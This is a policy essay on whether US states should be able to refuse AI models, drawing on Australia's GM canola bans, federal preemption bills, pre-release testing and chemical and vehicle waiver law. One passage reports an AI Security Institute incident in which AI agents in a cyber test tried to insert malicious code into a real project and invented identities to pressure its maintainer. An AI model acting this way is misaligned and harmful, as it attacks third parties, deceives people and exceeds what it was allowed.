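State laws on how AI is used resemble the Australian crop bans more closely than the frontier laws do. New South Wales left Bayer's licence in place but restricted what farmers in the state could plant. Similarly, a state can leave a model on the market but restrict what local employers, landlords or schools do with it.

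### The 2025 moratorium and what followed it

Since mid-2025 the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws in several ways. These are the main ones:

| Attempt | State laws affected | Federal replacement | Expiry | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI | None | Ten years, later cut to five | Senate removed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Whichever laws agencies challenge | None, though it asked for a bill | None | Still in dispute |
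| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Frameworks, incident reports, outside assessors | Three years | Sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | The same subjects, plus emergency orders | None in the sponsors' summary | Not passed |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unpublished extent | Duty of care and power to block models | Unpublished | Not passed |

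The broadest federal attempt to override state AI laws was a moratorium that Republicans put in a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Laws that made AI easier to build or use would have been exempt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes a moratorium of this kind from ordinary preemption because it suspends the states' power temporarily and doesn't have to replace state laws with a federal one. The equivalent for GM crops would have been Australia's federal government forbidding the states to ban GM canola for ten years without ever setting up a national regulator. The Center also noted that a revived moratorium would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, because it could no longer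 be included in a budget bill.

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to override state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would have limited state regulation of AI development while keeping some state consumer protection powers. House Democrats introduced an opposing bill the same day to protect the states' right to make AI laws (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

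### The December 2025 executive order

In an executive order on 11 December 2025, President Trump criticised "50 discordant" state standards and told federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. It also asked for a draft federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety and states' own use of AI.

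A president can't repeal a state statute, so news reports that Trump's executive order had "blocked" state AI laws were wrong, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) pointed out. The order does bind federal agencies, unlike the White House document that Judge Callahan discounted in the Maui case. But to override a state law, the agencies still need a basis in a federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution.

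The threats do not seem to have deterred the states much. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed its law the next summer. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. New York softened its bill after the order, but Hochul had already agreed the changes with legislators when she signed it. She said they were needed because the bill was vague.

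Colorado became the test case in court, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer from Addicting Info. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reported in late November 2026 (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). A federal win over Colorado's law might not settle much about SB 53, because Colorado's rule against discrimination raises different legal questions from SB 53's duty to publish safety plans.

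### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would set federal rules in place of the state laws it overrode.

Those rules closely followed the three states' laws. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, as in California. They would also have to hire a private assessor licensed by the federal government, called an independent verification organisation, to check at least every six months whether they were managing catastrophic risks adequately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would run the system, and its annual funding would rise from $15 million to $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked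 Questions* (2026).

For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They would keep their laws on the use and deployment of AI, as well as general laws on subjects such as civil rights, privacy and product liability. The time limit was meant to force Congress to return to the subject.

Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized" and listed only AB 2013 and part of SB 942 as preempted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish between the two categories. California could no longer have enforced SB 53 as state law under either label, although its attorney general could have enforced the federal version.

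The Future of Privacy Forum expected the line between regulating AI development and regulating its use to be hard to draw. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive. If that law also required a company to change how it trained or tested the model, a court might treat it as regulating development. Many state laws regulate both development and use.

The federal version was also weaker than the state laws in some ways. Its reporting deadline was 15 days, compared with three in New York and Illinois. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, it did not require companies to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. It was stronger on outside assessment, since even the Illinois audit only checks compliance.

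### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors rewrote the draft in July and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill would bar states from imposing duties on developers on three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would leave in place laws protecting children, general consumer and privacy laws, and states' rules on their own purchases of AI.

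Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the June draft was too broad but now supports the bill, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. However, the sponsors' summary does not mention the three-year limit, so the narrower preemption may also be permanent.

The bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed assessor. Smaller companies that spend at least $1 billion would need an annual compliance audit.

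Assessors would apply a test that Australia's Gene Technology Regulator is not allowed to use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines mitigation as adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would therefore have to estimate benefits, which Australian officials had advised against for GM crops. The developer being assessed would also be the assessor's client, a conflict of interest reflected in the bill's requirement for an annual report to Congress on whether assessors are independent of the industry.

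The July bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The company can demand a hearing and then go to a federal court in Washington. Violations cost up to $10 million a day. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

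State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue for penalties. A federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

Under this bill, a state probably could not require its own licenses for frontier models. The preemption clause covers any requirement that a developer get outside approval before releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. But a state could bar its own offices from using a model, and could restrict how local businesses used it as long as the state imposed no duty on the developer over training, testing or release.

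A flat ban on offering a named model in the state is harder to classify. It requires no disclosure, audit or incident report, so the clause does not obviously cover it. The model's developer would argue that Congress could not have meant to forbid state licences but allow state bans. The state could reply, as the Ninth Circuit did in the Maui case, that Congress could have written a broader clause but did not.

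The word "new" may also cause disputes, because the clause stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets, but California could argue that obligations already in force when Congress acted are not new. If the sponsors want to displace existing laws, they would be wise to say so in the bill.

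### The Senate draft

The Senate's leading proposal would go further than the House bills in controlling models. Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating it with Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described the terms in September, based on what Senate aides and others told Reuters.

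Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but its text was not public, so the exceptions and any time limit were unknown.

The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one.

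A power to block model releases would bring American law closer to the Gene Technology Act than the House bills would, since they let the government intervene only once a danger is imminent. It would also make the question of state refusals more pressing. If the federal government examined a model and chose not to block it, a state that still objected would be disputing a national safety decision. No state can do that today because the federal government makes no such decisions.

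### Arguments over a single national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the states' work was serious but that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". This is true of the dangers the frontier laws address, because a stolen model or an AI-designed pathogen would threaten people in every state. Wyoming can do little about either. Trahan's office adds that shared enforcement keeps the federal government from being a "single point of failure".

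In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored both versions, said he prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". That argument is weaker for this bill, which would displace the frontier laws but keep most of the laws on uses of AI. The frontier laws resemble one another because New York and Illinois modelled theirs on California's, while the laws on uses vary far more. A company that complained about fifty sets of rules in 2025 would still face most of them. The better argument for the bill is that nothing else would stop the frontier laws from diverging in the future.

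Opponents think a national rule would stop the states from responding to new dangers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called preemption a "generational mistake" and objected that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

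Some critics would accept a different federal law. The Center for American Progress favours federal standards that states can exceed, as under the Clean Air Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but thought it should not pass. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act goes some way towards both, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to its preemption clause and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations.

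The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues that a weak federal standard works like a moratorium because it stops states from passing strict ones. GM labeling supports this concern, since Congress displaced Vermont's labeling law years before a weaker federal label became compulsory. The FRONTIER Act sets 180-day deadlines for its main regulations, which would help prevent a similar delay if the government met them.

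The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The sponsors therefore need a bill strict enough to justify overriding the states but mild enough for the president to sign.

### Testing before release

The federal government examines some models before the public can use them. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which certain developers can share new models with the government up to 30 days before release for national security and cybersecurity assessment. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

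Within two weeks the government also acted without a company's consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

In October 2026 the legal website Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which argued that the result is licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive because a developer that may legally decline to share a model has still seen the government remove a competitor's products, and so has good reason to wait for approval the law does not require.

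Australia's Regulator publishes its findings, so a state can accept its view on safety and still ban a crop on other grounds. The American framework, viewed as a form of licensing, gives state governments no comparable findings to accept or reject. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

LawAI drew a similar lesson from Anthropic's case, writing that the government needed to address such risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by making emergency orders the only federal response to an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to restrict a model by citing another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

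### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain but think the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse and must be reintroduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees on 23 July, with no vote. The bill's sponsors come from both parties, so they could reintroduce it under either majority. The Senate negotiations are less certain, because Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's timetable or the Commerce Committee's.

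The states' position improves the longer Congress goes without passing a federal law. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and companies that have already paid to comply with them may have less to gain from a federal law that replaces them.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia has not taken Powles and Yusoff's advice to apply its gene technology model to AI. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws and regulators, supported by an AI Safety Institute that tests models and gives advice but does not license models. Because there is no national licence for AI, states have no approval to opt out of, but they can still decide how their own schools, hospitals and police use AI.

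The European Union has gone furthest towards a single set of rules. Its AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state, and according to its preamble, governments may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. Governments may still protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, and may pass stricter laws on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. National authorities can also act against an AI system they find dangerous, but the Commission can review the measure if it or another member state objects.

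Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for the general-purpose models that American states call frontier models. EU governments therefore lack the kind of opt-out for AI models that they have for GM crops. A government that thinks a model is unsafe has to persuade the Commission to act.

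## Where the comparison between GM crops and AI fails

Australia let its states ban a nationally approved crop. The bans cost canola growers a modest sum and left the Regulator's work largely unchanged. It is tempting to conclude that a country could also let its states refuse an approved AI model, but that follows only if AI resembles GM canola in five ways:

1. A national body assesses the product's safety before any state refuses it.
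2. The state objects for a reason other than safety.
3. The state can keep the product out of its territory.
4. Refusal mainly affects the state that refuses.
5. The product stays the same after the assessment.

For AI, the answers depend on what the state is refusing, which might be a company training a model there, the model's release, a particular use such as therapy, or a data centre.

| | GM canola | Training | Release | Particular uses | Data centres |
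|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National safety assessment first | Yes | No | Voluntary and secret | Rarely | No |
| Objection other than safety | On paper | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
| State can keep it out | Mostly | Yes, but the finished model still arrives | Barely | Partly | Yes |
| Refusal mainly affects that state | Mostly | No | Not if the state is large | Mostly | Partly |
| Product stays the same | Yes | No finished product yet | No | No | The building does |

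### A national assessment that states could rely on

The Regulator assessed both canolas before anyone could sow them commercially. No American law requires a similar assessment of frontier models, although federal officials test some before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

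The legal basis for compulsory federal licensing of AI models is weak. Just Security, a law and policy website, pointed out that the president's June 2026 order on model testing could not have created such licensing without a statute, and expected the courts to stop any attempt. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued in August that the testing framework is voluntary "in name only". Even if that is true, the framework gives states no published finding like the one Victoria accepted from the Regulator.

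Developers don't need federal approval before they start training a model. California comes closest to regulating that stage, because its safety framework requirement extends to models that a company uses only internally, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. Particular uses of AI face a national check only where an older law covers the product, as medical device law does for some diagnostic software.

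### States on the stricter side

Australian states banned GM crops that a strict national regulator had approved. American states, by contrast, have mostly added AI safety duties where national law had none.

US states have also required less of AI developers than a licence. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found that the laws later passed in California, New York and Illinois dropped the shutdown requirement and largely matched what leading companies already did. Legislators in California and New York also removed compulsory outside evaluation before their bills became law.

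This reversal weakens the crop bans as an argument for overriding state AI laws. The Productivity Commission could recommend repealing the bans because the national Regulator had already dealt with safety. When South Australia lifted its ban, a national safety assessment still covered all GM canola grown there. No US regulator has yet done the same for frontier models, so if Congress displaced California's SB 53 without replacing it, developers would lose a safety duty and gain no national one.

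The federal government has been stricter than the states at least once. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that barred people who weren't US citizens from Anthropic's two most advanced models, a stronger step than any of the three state frontier laws provides for.

### Reasons for refusing

Australian states had to present their GM crop bans as marketing measures, whatever their politicians believed. American state laws on frontier AI could not meet that requirement because they are openly about catastrophic risk. A national AI law that copied the marketing limit would therefore prevent states from opting out over catastrophic risk, the main objection they have raised so far.

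Laws on particular uses of AI have more varied motives. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI as a therapist. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, noted that the governor wanted both to protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" and to protect the jobs of human therapists. AEI objected to the second reason, but Illinois was at least candid about it, because no federal clause gave the state a reason to hide either motive. Under a rule like Australia's, it would have had to leave patient protection out of its stated reasons.

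Data centres fit the Australian pattern best. Neighbours usually object to the electricity, water and land a data centre needs, and those objections have little to do with whether the models inside are safe. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), argued for national control of frontier testing but listed electricity and environmental policy among the subjects on which states should keep experimenting.

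### What a state can keep out

A state can police the movement of GM canola because farmers have to buy the seed, sow it in a visible field and truck the harvest away. Some canola still escapes as pollen or spilled seed, but the bans kept commercial crops out.

A state can stop a company from training a model on its territory, because training needs a large building full of chips. This achieves little if the company trains the model elsewhere and sells it to the state's residents over the internet. Tasmania would have been in a similar position if it had banned breeding GM canola but let its farmers sow GM seed from Victoria.

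The release of an AI model is harder to stop than the release of a GM crop. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block users by location, though some will disguise where they are. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and no government can recall them all. But a company can withdraw a model from its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, much faster than a farmer can clear a field of canola.

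The Illinois therapy ban shows how far a state can control a particular use. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, had stopped letting people in Illinois create profiles. So the ban worked on the product it named, but according to Fortune (2025), Ash told its blocked users that the "misguided legislation" had left general chatbots unregulated. The company had an interest in saying so, but the legal scholar Sara Gerke made much the same point in an interview with IGPA, a policy institute at the University of Illinois, published as *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*. She said that patients could still turn to ChatGPT for something like therapy, and that the maximum fine of $10,000 might not deter larger companies.

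People can use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT at home for a purpose their state has restricted, whereas farmers couldn't turn an ordinary plant into GM canola themselves. A state that wants to restrict a use of AI will therefore have more success with the people it licenses or employs, such as therapists, teachers and police officers, than with private individuals.

### How one state's rule can spread

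A ban on GM canola mostly affected the state that imposed it, apart from side effects such as South Australia's transport restrictions.

A large state's AI law can change what a company does everywhere. A developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and offers the same model across the country. It is unlikely to leave a market as big as California, where it may also be based. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies there. If a separate safety process for Californians would cost more than one process for everybody, the developer will follow California's rule nationwide. Legal scholars call the European version of this the Brussels effect.

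California's politicians were counting on their AI law to have influence outside the state. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom spoke of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders" while there was no comprehensive federal law. Built In's *Will California's New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* compared this strategy to earlier state rules on fuel efficiency and data privacy that became common practice elsewhere. It also warned that rules differing by state would be more disruptive for AI, because people anywhere can use a model within minutes of its release.

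There is some evidence that developers have responded this way. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic published a single Frontier Compliance Framework for its frontier models, with no separate process for California, and said it would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of twelve developers' safety frameworks, found that the framework's promise to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of an important update follows California's wording almost exactly.

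This is a national response to a state law, but a fairly small one. Anthropic says much of the framework came from practices it had followed since 2023, and other developers began publishing frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, before SB 53 existed. California seems to have made an existing practice compulsory and added some paperwork. The Anthropic example does not show that any developer trained or tested a model differently because of the law.

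A company can also respond to a state law by leaving the state. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois and stayed available everywhere else. Vermont's GM labeling law, however, changed food packages across the country, even though Vermont has far fewer people than Illinois. The difference is probably due to what the two laws required. Printing a few extra words on every package is cheap, but a therapy app that can't offer therapy has no product to sell. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strongest for disclosure rules and weakest for bans.

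States' rules on therapy chatbots have not converged either. Quartz (2026) found that six states regulated them in four different ways, so a chatbot that met Utah's disclosure rules could still violate Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy.

When a state's rule does spread, it raises an objection that the crop bans never did. Californian legislators may settle how companies manage the risks of models used by people in Texas, who can't vote them out. The law professor Frazier testified in 2025 at a congressional hearing whose title asked whether the country wanted a nationwide strategy or "Californication". The objection is weak when the rule only makes a company publish a document, but it would be stronger if California's law made the model slower, more expensive or less useful for everyone.

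Lehane welcomes the effect, provided that the states' laws match. OpenAI wants large states to create "a de facto national standard" in this way until Congress acts, an approach it calls reverse federalism, and Lehane warns against extra provisions that would make the laws diverge. This approach leaves little room for a state that disagrees.

Smaller countries are in the same position as smaller states. In *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), the Productivity Commission expected Australia to import much of its AI, so that rules in the main overseas markets would "by default" shape the AI that Australians use. An Australian state could decide whether its farmers grew GM canola, but it would have much less influence over how an American company built a model.

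### Harm that crosses borders

Banning a product protects a state only if the harm comes from having the product there. This was mostly true of GM canola, since pollen in New South Wales posed little risk to a grower in Tasmania. The main exception was commercial, since a barley grower could have lost a customer such as Saudi Arabia because another state grew a GM crop.

The harms that the frontier laws address do not weaken with distance. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AI agents in the test tried to insert malicious code and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A state ban on the model would not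 have protected that state's programmers from such an attack.

Other harms are more local. If an employer in Colorado uses a biased program to reject job applicants, most of those applicants probably live in or near Colorado, and a Colorado law can help them. Data centres fall in between. Their noise and water use are local, but several states may share a power grid, and a company refused in one state may build just across the border.

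Lehane concludes that states should not handle major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified information. This is a persuasive argument about who should test models, but it is less persuasive against a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident, which a state can impose without seeing classified information. Such a duty may even protect people in other states, because everyone benefits when a developer catches a dangerous model early. Cross-border harm is therefore a good reason to doubt that a state can protect itself by refusing a model, but a weaker reason to stop the state from placing duties on the developer.

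### Products that change after release

Farmers in 2026 could still sow canola under a licence from 2003. Breeders had since moved the inserted genes into other varieties, but the genes were the same ones the Regulator had assessed.

An AI model rarely stays the same for long. Its developer may retrain it or change its safeguards, and other companies build products on it. Yusoff cites a description of AI as a "system delivered dynamically through multiple hands", whose risks depend on who applies it. One of Yusoff's examples is an app that estimates fertility from body temperature. Under the European Union's AI Act, its risk category may depend on whether the company sells it to help people conceive or avoid pregnancy, even if the software is identical.

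State law partly allows for this. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review. But the developer initially decides which modifications are substantial.

Developers change their safety commitments as well as their models. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 per cent of important changes, a reader could not learn from the developer's own account what had changed and in which direction. For 30 per cent, the developer left the change out of that account.

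These figures need some caution. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu then checked about a third of the rows individually, and no one else coded the changes independently. Many of the judgements, such as whether a new phrase is weaker than an old one, are also debatable. Even so, the results cast some doubt on Anthropic's claim that SB 53 ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments. California requires a company to justify an important modification, but Zhu points out that it doesn't require a list of every commitment that changed, so a company could comply with the law and leave readers to find the weaker promises themselves.

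A state that accepted a national finding about an AI model would need to know which version the finding covered, a problem Australian states never had with GM canola.

### What the comparison can still teach

Yusoff would answer that a changing product is a reason to copy the Gene Technology Act. The Act has a process trigger, meaning it applies as soon as somebody uses gene technology on an organism. The AI Act, on Yusoff's account, has a product trigger and applies mainly when a finished system reaches the market. A law with a process trigger can cover a technology through research, release and later changes. Lawmakers can also relax it as evidence accumulates. For example, reforms in 2011 let many clinical trials of certain GM cell therapies go ahead without a licence, with review by a local biosafety committee.

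This is a good defence of the national regulator. It does much less for the state opt-outs.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) criticises European GM rules for regulating a technique rather than its results. Breeders can produce similar crops by mutagenesis (causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation), and those crops may be just as risky. AI laws that define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it could make the same mistake, because a model trained with less might be equally dangerous. California has a partial safeguard, since a state department must review the law's definitions every year.

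A comparison can be useful without being exact. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and concluded that the analogy was still useful, partly because it offers lessons from approaches that failed and makes radical proposals easier to take seriously. The crop bans can be useful in similar ways. They show, for example, that legally limiting the reasons a state may give for a ban does not control its politicians' motives. That lesson doesn't depend on any resemblance between GM crops and AI models.

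CSIS also argues that states are laboratories, testing different rules so that others can learn. South Australia did learn from its neighbours' experience with GM canola. But state laws on frontier AI may be poor experiments because their effects spread beyond the state. If a developer applies California's rule nationwide, no group of Americans uses its models without the rule, so there is no comparison group. The states' differing rules on therapy chatbots are a better experiment, at least for apps that obey them.

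The comparison between GM crops and AI therefore works best for particular uses of AI and for data centres. A state can refuse either within its own territory and bear most of the consequences itself, as it could with canola. It also need not refuse on safety grounds, though safety was part of the reason for refusing AI therapy.

The argument for letting states opt out of GM crops does not apply to the release of a frontier model. Congress could create the national assessment that AI lacks, and an assessor could reassess a model as it changed. But no statute could stop a cyberattack from crossing a state border, or stop a company from following a large state's rule everywhere when that is cheaper.

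## Ways to fit state vetoes into a national AI safety law

A national AI safety law could create a body that examines every frontier model for catastrophic risk before release, publishes its findings and can block a model it considers unsafe. The body would not study how chatbots affect children or where companies build data centres. The law would still have to specify what a state may do about a product the body has approved, or one it has never examined.

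Lawmakers have four main designs to choose from:

- A national ceiling stops states from adding to the national rules on AI models.
- A national floor applies the national rules everywhere but lets a state be stricter, up to a complete ban.
- An opt-out with listed grounds, on the Australian pattern, lets a state refuse for reasons named in the statute. The list leaves out any risk that the national body assesses.
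- Conditional preemption leaves a state law in force until the national body has acted on the same risk. The state law then yields on that risk only.

Under a ceiling or conditional preemption, lawmakers can also add waivers, which are exceptions that a national authority grants when a state asks. Australian states needed no such permission to ban GM canola.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a broad ceiling on state AI regulation. Its four-page outline would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and bar states from regulating AI development at all, but would keep generally applicable state laws, such as those against fraud. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* objects that nobody can tell when a burden becomes undue. The phrase comes from court decisions on interstate trade, where judges weigh a state law's burden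 against its local benefits. The White House outline doesn't require weighing benefits, so it might override a law that slowed AI adoption however much good the law did.

Past ceilings were narrower. LawAI contrasts the failed 2025 moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which left most state laws about aeroplanes in place even though governments had regulated air travel for decades and understood it fairly well. Congress could see what it was displacing in 1978, whereas a ceiling on AI law would also displace rules that nobody has written yet. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers those future laws more important than the existing ones.

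The Center for American Progress (2025) favours a floor that would include national bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. Some conservatives also want to leave room for the states. The Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* describes AI as too complex and fast-moving for a single top-down solution.

Other proposals make preemption depend on what the national law achieves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets minimum conditions for a federal law, including mandatory government standards, testing before release and independent checks. Under its proposal, a bill that fails to meet these conditions should displace no state law on frontier AI, and one that meets them should displace only state laws that do the specific job Congress has taken over. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress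 replaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with robust federal rules on the same subjects. Hung (2026), a law professor in Hong Kong, proposes combining conditional preemption with federal baselines, joint rulemaking and waivers.

These proposals mostly sort state laws by subject, whereas the Australian clause depends on the state's reason for a law. Sorting by subject avoids arguments about motive, but it leads to arguments over the boundaries between subjects, particularly between developing a model and using it.

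### Waivers for chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress rewrote in 2016, uses conditional preemption. In general, a state may restrict a chemical until the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) either finds that it presents no unreasonable risk or issues a final rule restricting it. The federal action overrides state restrictions from the date it takes effect. The statute's text, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, limits this override to the hazards, exposures, risks and uses that EPA covered. If EPA had studied a solvent in factories but not in household paint stripper, a state could still ban its use in paint stripper.

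States also keep the power to require monitoring and reports that no federal law requires, and to enforce rules identical to EPA's. People can still sue over injuries, and restrictions that a state imposed on a chemical before 22 April 2016 remain valid.

TSCA also preempts state laws temporarily. While EPA is evaluating a high-priority chemical, states cannot create new restrictions on the risks under study. This freeze starts when EPA defines the scope of its evaluation and ends when EPA publishes the result or its deadline passes, whichever comes first, so EPA cannot block states indefinitely by failing to finish.

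A state can ask for a waiver from either kind of preemption, but the tests differ:

| | After EPA has acted | While EPA is evaluating |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's discretion | May grant a waiver | Must grant one if the state qualifies |
| Scientific test | Best available science and the weight of the evidence | A concern based in peer-reviewed science |
| Other tests | Compelling conditions; no undue burden on interstate commerce; no breach of federal law | No undue burden on interstate commerce; no breach of federal law |
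| Time to decide | 180 days | 110 days |
| If EPA misses the deadline | No automatic waiver | The state gets its waiver ten days later |

A state can also get a waiver during an evaluation, without passing these tests, if it enacted or proposed its restriction early enough. This waiver lasts until EPA publishes the evaluation.

The White House's "undue burden" test therefore resembles one already in federal law. But TSCA's test concerns burdens on interstate commerce, not on an industry, and EPA must usually consider the state's scientific case too.

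### California's waivers for cars

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new motor vehicles. It made an exception for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had. California must ask EPA for a waiver before it enforces a standard. EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California was arbitrary in deciding that its standards, taken together, protect people at least as well as the federal ones, that California does not need the standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they conflict with the federal provisions on vehicle standards. Those provisions take account of feasibility, cost and the time manufacturers need.

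EPA has almost always granted California's waiver requests. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2024) counted more than 100 waivers, one refusal and one withdrawal. Since 1990 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers at least two years' notice. By 2024, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of them. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 per cent of new light vehicles registered in 2023. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards.

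EPA's one refusal, in 2008, blocked California's limits on greenhouse gases from cars. EPA reasoned that these gases spread evenly around the globe, so the limits did not address a problem peculiar to California. The next administration reversed the decision in 2009, but the same objection would apply to a state law on frontier models, because a stolen model threatens Nevada as much as California. A national AI law that required states to show "compelling and extraordinary conditions" could therefore block such laws however good the evidence for them was. The test TSCA applies while EPA is evaluating a chemical suits AI better, because a state can pass it with sound science about a harm that occurs everywhere.

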